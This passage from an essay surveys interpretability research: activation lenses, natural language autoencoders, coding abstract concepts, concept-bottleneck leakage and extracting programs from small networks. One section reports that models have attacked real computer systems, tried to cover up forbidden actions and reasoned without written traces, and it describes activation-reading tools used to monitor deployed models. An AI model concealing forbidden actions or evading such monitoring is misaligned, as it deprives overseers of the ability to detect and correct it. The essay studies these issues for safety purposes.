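Some of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians, which the original method weights the same as all the others. Their "J++ lens" groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight the groups, mostly by discarding the bad ones. It also filters out spurious tokens, but its output is still a list of single tokens. In their tests it found hidden intermediate steps more reliably, though they present the work as an early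 result.

### Descriptions in sentences

A natural language autoencoder has no such limit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

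|h − R(z)|².

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as if it were a word. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary language.

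The measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

Activation oracles, earlier models that answer questions about activations, need training examples whose answers researchers already know, whereas the main training here needs only activations.

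The descriptions have led to at least one discovery that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

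### Good reconstruction and true descriptions

A high score shows that a description carries enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation. The description may still be false, and the reconstructor may decode it differently from the way a human would read it. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that uses word order or odd phrasing to pass on numbers.

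To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Invented details are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims about a text were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved.

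Such errors probably persist through training because even the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty helps the reconstructor roughly locate the activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

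Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictory claims lowered the score substantially, which suggests that the reconstructor had been getting information from those claims. The researchers instead recommend that readers trust claims about a text's general theme more than names and quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens more than claims that appear once, because they are right more often.

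Those rules come from claims about the input, which one can check against the input itself. A claim that the model suspects a test or plans to deceive can't be checked that way, but interventions help. In one experiment, researchers instructed Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. Odd answers became much more common. The edit included no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model was using.

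An earlier edit, which changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

The J-space results suggest another reason to be cautious about the score. If much of the model's reasoning depends on a part of the activation with less than a tenth of the variance, a description could explain 80% of the variance and still leave that part out. Measuring how much the model's answers change when the rebuilt activation replaces the original would be a more direct test.

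### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Lewis Smith and other members described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

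Part of the reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is going well. The need to read activations has also become more urgent. Developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such cases often requires finding out what the model was representing when it acted.

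Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitoring deployed models. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

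## Writing an abstract concept as code

A function such as `is_harm` must return an answer for every input, so its code has to determine what counts as harm, whereas a description of an activation can use the word "harm" without doing so. A programmer could write the function as a rule, a comparison with typical examples, a program that generates examples, or a call to a trained classifier. How well each form works depends a lot on whether the concept is "triangle", "chair", "game" or "harm".

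### Rules

On the classical theory of concepts, every complex concept has a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this as a set of conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. Such definitions are easy to write as code:

```
def is_triangle(x):
    return x.closed and x.straight_sided and x.sides == 3

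def is_chair(x):
    return x.legs == 4 and x.has_back and x.seats == 1

def is_game(x):
    return x.has_rules and x.has_winner

def is_harm(act, person):
    return wellbeing(person, after=act) < wellbeing(person, without=act)
```

Only the triangle rule works. The chair rule rejects an office chair on a single column, and the game rule accepts an election but rejects a child bouncing a ball off a wall. The child comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which argues that board games, card games and ball games have no feature common to all, only overlapping similarities like those within a family.

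The harm rule fails if two people poison someone at the same moment and either dose alone would have been fatal. The victim would have died even if one of the poisoners had not acted, so the function returns no harm for either of them. The function also calls `wellbeing`, which nobody has written and which would be the hardest part to write.

Philosophers have not had much more success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), few definitions of this kind succeed and all are controversial. Edmund Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and after dozens of papers philosophers still have not agreed on a replacement.

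Even for triangles, the rule doesn't describe how people classify. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) found that educated adults often reject triangles with three unequal sides, and that some classify the number 798 as odd, even among people who could state the rule. The code above therefore defines the mathematical concept correctly but is a poor model of the concept people use when they look at a shape.

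### Prototypes

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people categorise things by comparing them with a prototype. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Wittgenstein. It explains why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to recognise them as fruit. As code:

```
def is_chair(x):
    return similarity(features(x), average_chair) > 0.7
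```

A chair with three legs or no back can now pass if enough of its other features match. But the result depends on each feature's weight. Suppose the prototype of a triangle has three sides, equal sides and a flat base. A tilted triangle with unequal sides matches one feature, while a square on a flat base matches two. If having three sides counts for three points instead of one, the triangle scores 3 and the square scores 2. A threshold between those scores accepts exactly the three-sided shapes, so the prototype is again equivalent to a rule.

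Similarity also fails when appearances mislead. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. Judging harm by appearance could confuse an operation with a stabbing and miss slow lead poisoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of chairs purchased on a Wednesday, which have no prototype. A programmer can define this category by adding a condition to an existing chair function: `is_chair(x) and x.bought_on == "Wednesday"`.

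Language models may use something close to a prototype when they infer a concept from examples. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave small models lists of four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers. They averaged the four words' initial vectors and applied a single matrix that stretched some directions and shrank others. The result predicted how the list changed the model's activations about as well as a more flexible non-linear method, even for categories they had left out when fitting the matrix. So the models seem to weight features in a similar way across categories when comparing words. Most of the categories were familiar, though, and the result might not hold for unfamiliar ones.

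### Concepts defined by other concepts

The "theory theory" explains the dog example better. It holds that concepts get their content from their links to one another, as the terms of a scientific theory do. Even a child has a rudimentary theory of biology in which being a dog depends on hidden properties rather than looks. Similarly, a chair might be defined as something that people make for one person to sit on. Code for this definition would need functions for making, purposes and sitting.

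Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey originally written in 2022, describes representing concepts as sets of interdependent programs. For example, the programs for blue, yellow and green have to agree that mixing the first two colours gives the third:

```
assert mix(BLUE, YELLOW) == GREEN
```

The drawback is that changing one function can change the meaning of many others. If concepts depend on everything connected to them, two people with different beliefs about furniture may not share the concept of a chair, and a person who reads a book about furniture may end up with a different concept than before. Some philosophers therefore allow a concept to have several structures, such as a prototype for quick judgements and a theory for careful ones. In code, such a concept would be one name that refers to several functions.

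### Programs that generate examples

A program can also represent a concept by producing instances of it. For triangles, it could pick three random points and join them. Classifying a shape then means estimating how likely the program was to have produced it. Such a program captures more of a concept's structure than a yes/no test does, but it can produce only what its parts allow. For example, a program that builds chairs from a seat, legs and a back cannot produce a beanbag chair.

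The best-known system of this kind learned handwritten characters. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, represented each character as a short program that chooses pen strokes, builds them from simpler movements and specifies where they join. Running the program again gives a slightly different drawing of the same character. The probability of a character, one drawing of it and the resulting image is

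P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing).

The system learned these probabilities from 30 alphabets. It then received one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another example of that character among 20 images. It searched for programs that could have drawn the first image and checked how well they could be adjusted to draw each of the 20.

| Classifier | Errors (%) |
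|---|---|
| People | 4.5 |
| Program learner | 3.3 |
| Program learner limited to one stroke per character | 14.0 |
| Neural network designed for this task | 8.0 |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5 |

With only five alphabets to learn from, the program learner's error rate stayed near 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%. The programs could also draw new characters, and judges who tried to tell these drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

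Lake and colleagues built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, which is a large head start. Even so, the programs did not explicitly represent symmetry or optional parts, such as the crossbar in a 7. Neural networks later improved at the classification task, but *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reported that no new algorithm had attempted all five of the original tasks, which also included drawing and inventing characters.

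Generating games is harder, but Davidson, Todd and colleagues had some success in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024). They collected 98 games that people invented for a simulated child's bedroom and translated each into a program that could score a player's actions. Their system then generated new programs. Raters scored the generated games about the same as human ones when they were similar in kind, but found the less similar ones less human-like and less fun to watch. All the games were scored and for one player, so they cover only a small part of the range of games Wittgenstein discussed.

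A generator for harm would need to produce harmful events and nothing else. Writing it would take much the same knowledge as writing `is_harm`.

### Growing a library

Lake and colleagues' system learned its basic pen movements from the 30 alphabets, but the researchers fixed in advance how movements combine into strokes and strokes into characters. A later system, DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), can add new functions to the language in which it writes its programs. It starts with a few basic functions and a set of problems, then repeats three steps. It searches for programs that solve the problems, turns code that the solutions share into new library functions, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. Some of the network's training problems come from random programs built from the library, which the researchers call dreams.

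DreamCoder adds a function when that reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose a fragment is 10 symbols long and its name takes one. Naming the fragment increases the total from 10 symbols to 11 if it occurs in one program, but reduces it from 20 to 12 if it occurs in two. In practice, DreamCoder also rewrites programs to expose similarities that aren't visible in the original code.

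On list problems, the system learned a function for filtering a list, used it to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. The sorting program needed only five function calls. Written with the original functions, it needed 32, and finding that version by brute force would have taken more than 10⁷² years. On text-editing problems, learning raised the share the system solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6%.

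The physics results are closer to what people usually mean by an abstract concept. Starting from arithmetic and basic operations on lists, DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It also wrote a general inverse-square function and used it for both gravity and electric force. But these problems all came with numerical examples that a correct program had to reproduce. Nobody has a comparable set of examples for harm, and DreamCoder adds a concept to its library only if the concept shortens the solutions to its problems.

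### Language models as programmers

Language models have made the search much easier because they are trained on a great deal of code and can suggest plausible programs. In LILO, a later system described in *VeriBase* (2026), a language model writes programs and documents the functions in the system's library. VeriBase itself builds libraries of theorems about how reusable code behaves. One of the models in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) drops the explicit goal of shortening code. In that model, GPT-5.2 writes helper functions as needed for a pattern puzzle and keeps them while it refines its answer.

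Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, represent a concept as several competing hypotheses, each with an English description and a Python program. A language model proposes them, and Bayes' rule weights them:

P(hypothesis | examples) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(examples | hypothesis).

The first term on the right favours short descriptions, and the second favours programs that fit the examples. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, the system predicted which ones people would find hard. With five proposals, its predictions were far better than those of an older system that tried up to 500,000 programs.

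It also reproduced how the order of examples affects people's guesses. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and stick with it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. A single program for the final concept would not capture this difference, because the examples are the same in both cases.

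LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used a language model to work out which wrong rule a person had followed in a puzzle. In these puzzles, people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the model made small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept an edited version only if running it gave exactly that answer. They found such programs for 49% of the human errors they examined and a similar share of errors by AI models.

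One of these programs picks the rightmost object, while the correct rule picks the least common one. It fits the first two examples but fails the third. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the error programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the same procedure was aimed at correct answers. So people seem to oversimplify. But the method found two different programs for a typical error, and starting every search from the correct program limits which mistakes it can find. The rule it finds could explain a person's answer but may not be the one they had in mind.

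### Calls to a classifier

Some judgements are impractical to write in Python. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' program, for example, used a language model to judge whether a product matched a shopper's answer to a question.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, make this combination of code and classifier their general approach. In simplified form, their concept of orange is

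```
def orange(x):
    return cosine(encode(x), ORANGE)
```

where `encode` is a neural network and `ORANGE` is a learned vector. The code determines how concepts combine, so a program can find orange cylinders by applying `orange` and `cylinder` to the same object. This structure helps with learning. After training on a tenth of a standard set of questions about simple scenes, an early system of this kind answered 98.9% correctly, well ahead of its competitors.

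One could write `chair`, `game` and `harm` in the same way, given enough labelled examples. This would be worse for triangles, because the rule is already right about shapes that no training set contains. For harm, a reader could see every line of code that uses the concept without learning why a particular act counts, because the definition would again be inside the network, with all the difficulties described in the earlier sections.

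### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models try to make a network's own intermediate steps readable. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, one part of the model predicts the values of named concepts from the input, and another predicts the final label from those values:

```
concepts = g(image)
label = f(concepts)
```

A model that identifies birds might have slots for wing colour and beak shape. Researchers train each slot on human labels, and a user who sees a wrong value can correct it. These slots are much easier to interpret than a residual stream because each one has a name and it is clear which part of the model writes it and which part reads it.

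A slot can hold information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men and stores the name of a basketball team in its "young" slot. Suppose the slot is 0.90 for a young person and 0.10 for an older one, and the model adds 0.05 whenever the team's name is visible. Rounding still gives the right age group every time, so the slot looks perfectly accurate. But a flexible enough final classifier can distinguish 0.95 from 0.90 and use the team's name to predict the person's sex.

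Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a slot sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept and minimal if it keeps nothing else, using terms from information theory. Training a slot to predict youth pushes it towards being sufficient, but not towards being minimal. Rounding every slot to 0 or 1 would remove the extra 0.05, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage can occur even when slots hold only those two values, presumably because the model's mistakes can carry information. For example, if the model wrongly sets a slot to "young" mostly for people in team shirts, the slot still carries some information about shirts.

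One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concept values. If those values allow at most 80% and the model gets 88%, the leakage is 8 points. Leakage can also make human corrections harmful. Changing 0.95 to exactly 1 makes the slot a better record of youth, but it erases the team's name, which may make the final answer worse.

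Low leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero on leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Some designs deliberately give the final classifier a second route to the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that removing this route can make such models much less accurate. This is a fair objection to requiring a strict bottleneck, because a short list of human concepts may not contain enough information for the task. If two species have the same wings and beaks, a model with only those concepts cannot tell them apart.

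The name on a slot is only a label, like a variable name in a program, which the computer ignores. The slot may still hold the concept. Conceptual atomism is the philosophical view that a concept needs no internal definition and gets its content from its relation to the world. On this view, the "young" slot represents youth if its value depends on people's ages in the right way. A researcher could test this by changing a person's apparent age but not their shirt, then the shirt but not the age. Only the first change should affect the slot's value, and changing that value directly should affect the final answer as a change of age would. Concept accuracy is the easiest figure to report, but it can be perfect for a slot that fails both tests.

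## Extracting whole programs from small networks

A network that can sort lists must contain some procedure for sorting, even though nobody wrote one. Researchers have tried to extract such procedures as readable code that should compute what the network computes. They have had most success with small networks trained on a single task, such as sorting, copying or adding binary numbers. A programmer could write most of these programs in a few minutes, so the code is interesting mainly as an account of what the network does.

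### RASP and Tracr

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. As Bau Lab's *Thinking Like Transformers* explains, a RASP program starts with the input's tokens and their positions. Element-wise operations work on the values at each position separately, as an MLP does. A pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`, does the work of an attention head. `select` compares positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. In simplified form, this code finds the previous token at every position:

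```
s = select(key=position, query=position, key == query - 1)
previous = aggregate(s, token)
```

At the "t" in "cat", `select` marks only the position before it, so `previous` is "a". Bau Lab's *RASP* also describes `selector_width`, a function that counts the marked positions. If `select` marks every pair of equal letters in "banana", the widths are 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, which is how often each letter occurs.

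Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that does the same thing. The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* points out that this is an easy way to get transformers paired with correct descriptions, which anyone building a decompiler needs. But Tracr lays out each network according to its program, and trained networks have no such program to start from, so success on Tracr's networks doesn't show that a decompiler will work on trained ones.

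### From a recurrent network to Python

An early system for trained networks was MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, applied to recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, that it updates at each step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here x is the input, h is the hidden state, y is the output, and f and g are small MLPs.

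MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on a large test set. It then simplifies the parameters by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which can be done without changing the outputs. It looks for coordinates in which many parameters are zero or close to whole numbers, and rounds those that are close to whole numbers.

Next, MIPS turns the network into a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and input. This is possible when the hidden states fall into separate clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. In other networks, the clusters form a grid, and MIPS converts their positions to whole numbers. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so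 the values can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Finally, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them in a Python loop. With clearer variable names, its program for binary addition is

```
carry = 0
for x, y in zip(first, second):
    output = carry ^ x ^ y
    carry = carry + x + y > 1
```

where `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, with the lowest digit first. It outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4. The carried digit, which researchers have had trouble finding in language models, is here one of the two bits that the clusters represent.

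The simplification step makes extracted programs much easier to read. One network had to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without simplification, the extracted program started its variables at values such as 198 and 483 and updated them with lines such as `b-c-d-e+x+480`. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, wrote correct programs from examples for 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so a working network existed for each of the 30 tasks on which MIPS failed. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, which caused the search for a formula to fail. In other cases the network stored continuous quantities instead of a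 limited set of states, as it did when it had to output the number that had occurred most often.

### Translating a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method starts with a program that matches the whole network exactly but is far too long to read, then shortens it. The programs are written in D-RASP, their own version of RASP. Its `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its `aggregate` turns the scores into attention weights. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the next token.

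At the start of the network, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. When an attention head takes the dot product of a query and a key, this sum expands into four parts:

(token + position) · (token + position) = token · token + token · position + position · token + position · position

The formula leaves out the head's query and key matrices, which apply to every part. Each part becomes one `select` line with its own matrix. In the matrix for token · token, each row and column stands for a token, so a person can look up how strongly an "a" attends to an earlier "b". The residual stream's coordinates, which have no labels, do not appear in the program. This avoids having to decide which directions in the stream stand for concepts, at least until an MLP mixes several variables.

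Layer normalisation complicates this by subtracting the average of the stream's numbers and dividing by their spread (the standard deviation) before a head or an MLP reads them. The activations (2, 6) and (0, 8) both have an average of 4, with spreads of 2 and 4, so both become (−1, 1). Because the spread depends on everything in the stream, the effect of one variable depends on all the others, and the sum no longer separates into parts.

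Huang and colleagues therefore replace the spread with a learned constant. With a constant of 2, the two activations become (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). They prove that if this replacement leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, some D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs, and they show how to write that program from the network's parameters. The condition may not be very strict, since Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that they could fine-tune trained language models to work without ordinary layer normalisation with little loss in performance.

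The exact program grows extremely quickly with depth. It starts with two variables, the token and the position. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a copy of every variable, moved from other positions, which multiplies the number of variables by five. If the MLP then adds a transformed copy of each, that number doubles, so each layer multiplies it by ten. The fourth layer therefore receives 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of them, which makes 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. The full program for a four-layer network of this kind has 16,201,616 lines, while the program for a one-layer network has 56.

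### Shortening the program

To shorten the program, the researchers give every connection in the network a gate that can switch it off and put a constant in place of its signal. They train the gates to minimise

(difference from the original network's predictions) + λ × (number of connections kept).

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches less well. The method works in stages, first removing connections between whole heads and MLPs, then individual paths, then individual `select` lines, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

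An extracted program is judged by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the original network at every position that counts. Because the program is compared with the network's predictions rather than the correct answers, a good program should also reproduce the network's mistakes. An extraction counts as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and the shortest program that reaches this level is kept.

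The last step is to replace learned matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position", "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits an MLP, the researchers study its inputs and outputs by hand. Manual study is still common because the library replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs.

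The simplest interesting result comes from networks trained to output the most frequent letter in a string. Leaving out a setting that makes it ignore special markers, the extracted program is

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that the head attends equally to every position so far. `a1` therefore holds the share of the input that each token makes up. For "banana", with a marker at the start and another at the end, the shares develop as follows:

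| Position | b | a | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| n | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| n | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| a | 1/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| End marker | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 |

The second line gives each letter a score proportional to its share, and the third uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The library multiplies its matrices by 10,000, so at the end marker, "a" scores 3,750 and "n" scores 2,500. The softmax then gives "a" a probability of almost exactly 1. The one-layer network's 56 lines and the four-layer network's 16,201,616 lines both reduced to this program.

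MIPS failed on this kind of task because it looks for whole numbers or bits. D-RASP handles fractions easily, and an attention head that attends equally everywhere computes them automatically. `a1` is also as clear as a variable in ordinary code. It holds one share per token, which the first line writes and the second reads.

### Copying, brackets and counting

A network trained to copy a string in which no token repeats produced a slightly longer program. Its main steps are

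```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
```

The first two lines store the previous token at every position. The other two find the position whose previous token matches the current one, and fetch the token there. If the string is "dgk" and the network has just written "d", the match is at "g", because "d" comes before it. In "dgdk" this rule would find both "g" and "k". One network had learned to handle strings in which single tokens repeat but pairs do not. It combines each token with the two before it and matches on pairs.

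Another network had to recognise well-nested brackets up to four levels deep. Its program also begins with shares of the input, now for opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. After "(()" these are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The start marker always occurs exactly once, so dividing by its share turns the others back into counts. In ordinary code, the rule is

```
depth = (opening - closing) / start
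may_open  = depth < 4
may_close = depth > 0
may_end   = depth == 0
```

After "(()", the depth is 1, so the string may continue with either bracket but may not end. The extracted program contains one learned function rather than these comparisons, and the researchers worked out the rule by looking at the function's outputs for sample inputs. This is much easier than interpreting a residual stream, because the function's inputs and outputs have names. But someone still has to do it, and the rule could be wrong for inputs they didn't look at.

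In a counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and writes out every number from one to the other. Where a programmer would use `n + 1`, the extracted program uses a matrix that maps "12" to "13", "13" to "14" and so on, so the network seems to have learned a table of successors instead of addition. A table was really the only option, since each number was a separate token and nothing in the tokens' form showed that 13 follows 12.

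### Which networks gave up a program

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier theory had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program, so the researchers expected extraction to work for the networks that generalised. Each formal language in their tests is a set of strings defined by a rule, like the nested brackets, and the network has to predict which symbols may come next.

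| Type of task | Tasks | Generalised | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal language | 17 | 14 | 9 |

No network generalised on six of the tasks, including addition and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and they extracted no program for any of these. Architecture mattered less than one might expect. Two one-layer networks trained on the counting task differed only in their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. One generalised and yielded a program, while the other did neither.

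Whether a network generalised did not always predict whether a program could be extracted from it. The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting values. On a task with three interleaved strings, they extracted programs from two networks that did not generalise. For copying strings with unique pairs, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs. The 90% threshold applies before the last simplifications. In two of the published programs, substituting library operations lowered match accuracy to 86% and 80%, although the average over all programs stayed at about 95%.

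Programs extracted from different networks were often alike. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter yielded the same three-line program, although the connections left after pruning formed seven different patterns. The program therefore left out details that varied between networks, such as which head did the computation.

### Networks built for conversion

Another approach is to train a network that is easy to convert into a program. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced such a network, the Discrete Transformer. Each layer appends new numbers to the residual stream instead of adding to old ones, so the numbers stay separate. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLPs consist of small units that usually take just two numbers each.

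During training, the network's choices about which numbers to read start soft, as weighted mixes of the candidates, and gradually become hard. If two candidate inputs have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27 (ignoring some randomness in the actual method). Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.1 first gives weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, which practically selects the first input. The temperature falls during training until each unit reads definite variables.

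The researchers then test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They fit a formula to each MLP unit and substitute the pieces into one another, working back from the output. For the task of deciding whether the last two bits differ, the result might look like this:

```
previous = bits[i-1]
answer = (bits[i] - previous) ** 2
```

The Discrete Transformer did about as well as MIPS on the tasks they shared, and it also handled tasks that need continuous intermediate values. It is a sensible way to get a program for a task, but much less useful for finding out what an existing network does, because it requires training a new one. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the architecture's constraints could steer training towards different but equivalent programs, so any one of them is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer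 would solve the task.

### Learning as a search for programs

Many interpretability researchers suspect that deep learning works because training effectively searches for simple programs that explain the data. If so, any network that generalises well should contain such a short program.

The best-known example is a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. The network saw about 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, while still failing on the rest. After much more training, it fairly suddenly began to get the others right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how in 2023. The network had placed the numbers on circles and was adding angles. Its score for each possible answer c to a + b was a sum of terms of the form

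cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few whole numbers k. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7. Then a + b − c is 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1. For wrong answers, the cosines partly cancel.

Both the memorised table and the circular method fit the training pairs, but a penalty on large parameters favoured the circular method. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that an image network with enough capacity to memorise random labels can still generalise well from real ones. Supporters of the program view compare this tendency to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s that considers every program that fits the data and favours short ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and nobody has shown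 that training approximates it.

The idea is also hard to state precisely. A table of memorised answers is a program too, so the claim has to be that training favours *short* programs. But programs are discrete and parameters are continuous. One can gradually change the parameters of a network that memorises into those of a network that uses the circular method, and there may be no definite point at which one program becomes the other.

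A bigger difficulty is that the clean examples come from tasks that people chose because they have short solutions. To answer questions about capital cities, a program needs a table of capitals, and no clever algorithm can replace it. I find it hard to see why

 a network that has learned millions of such facts would, as a whole, amount to a short program. Huang and colleagues also think it unlikely that an entire language model would reduce to a simple RASP program. They do think it might contain simple sub-programs, since researchers have found the two-step copying method in real language models.

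### When extraction fails

A failed extraction can mean that the network contains no short program, that it contains one the chosen language can't express, or that the method missed a program that was there. Supporters of the program view often point to a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip running Atari games. Disabling transistors one at a time revealed little about how the games worked, even though the chip was running programs. The study is a good reason not to conclude too much from a failed extraction, but if no failure can count against the program view, the view can't be used to predict anything.

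The two counting networks are a better test. The method found a program in one of them, so both the method and D-RASP were adequate for the task. The other network probably solved short inputs in a different, messier way.

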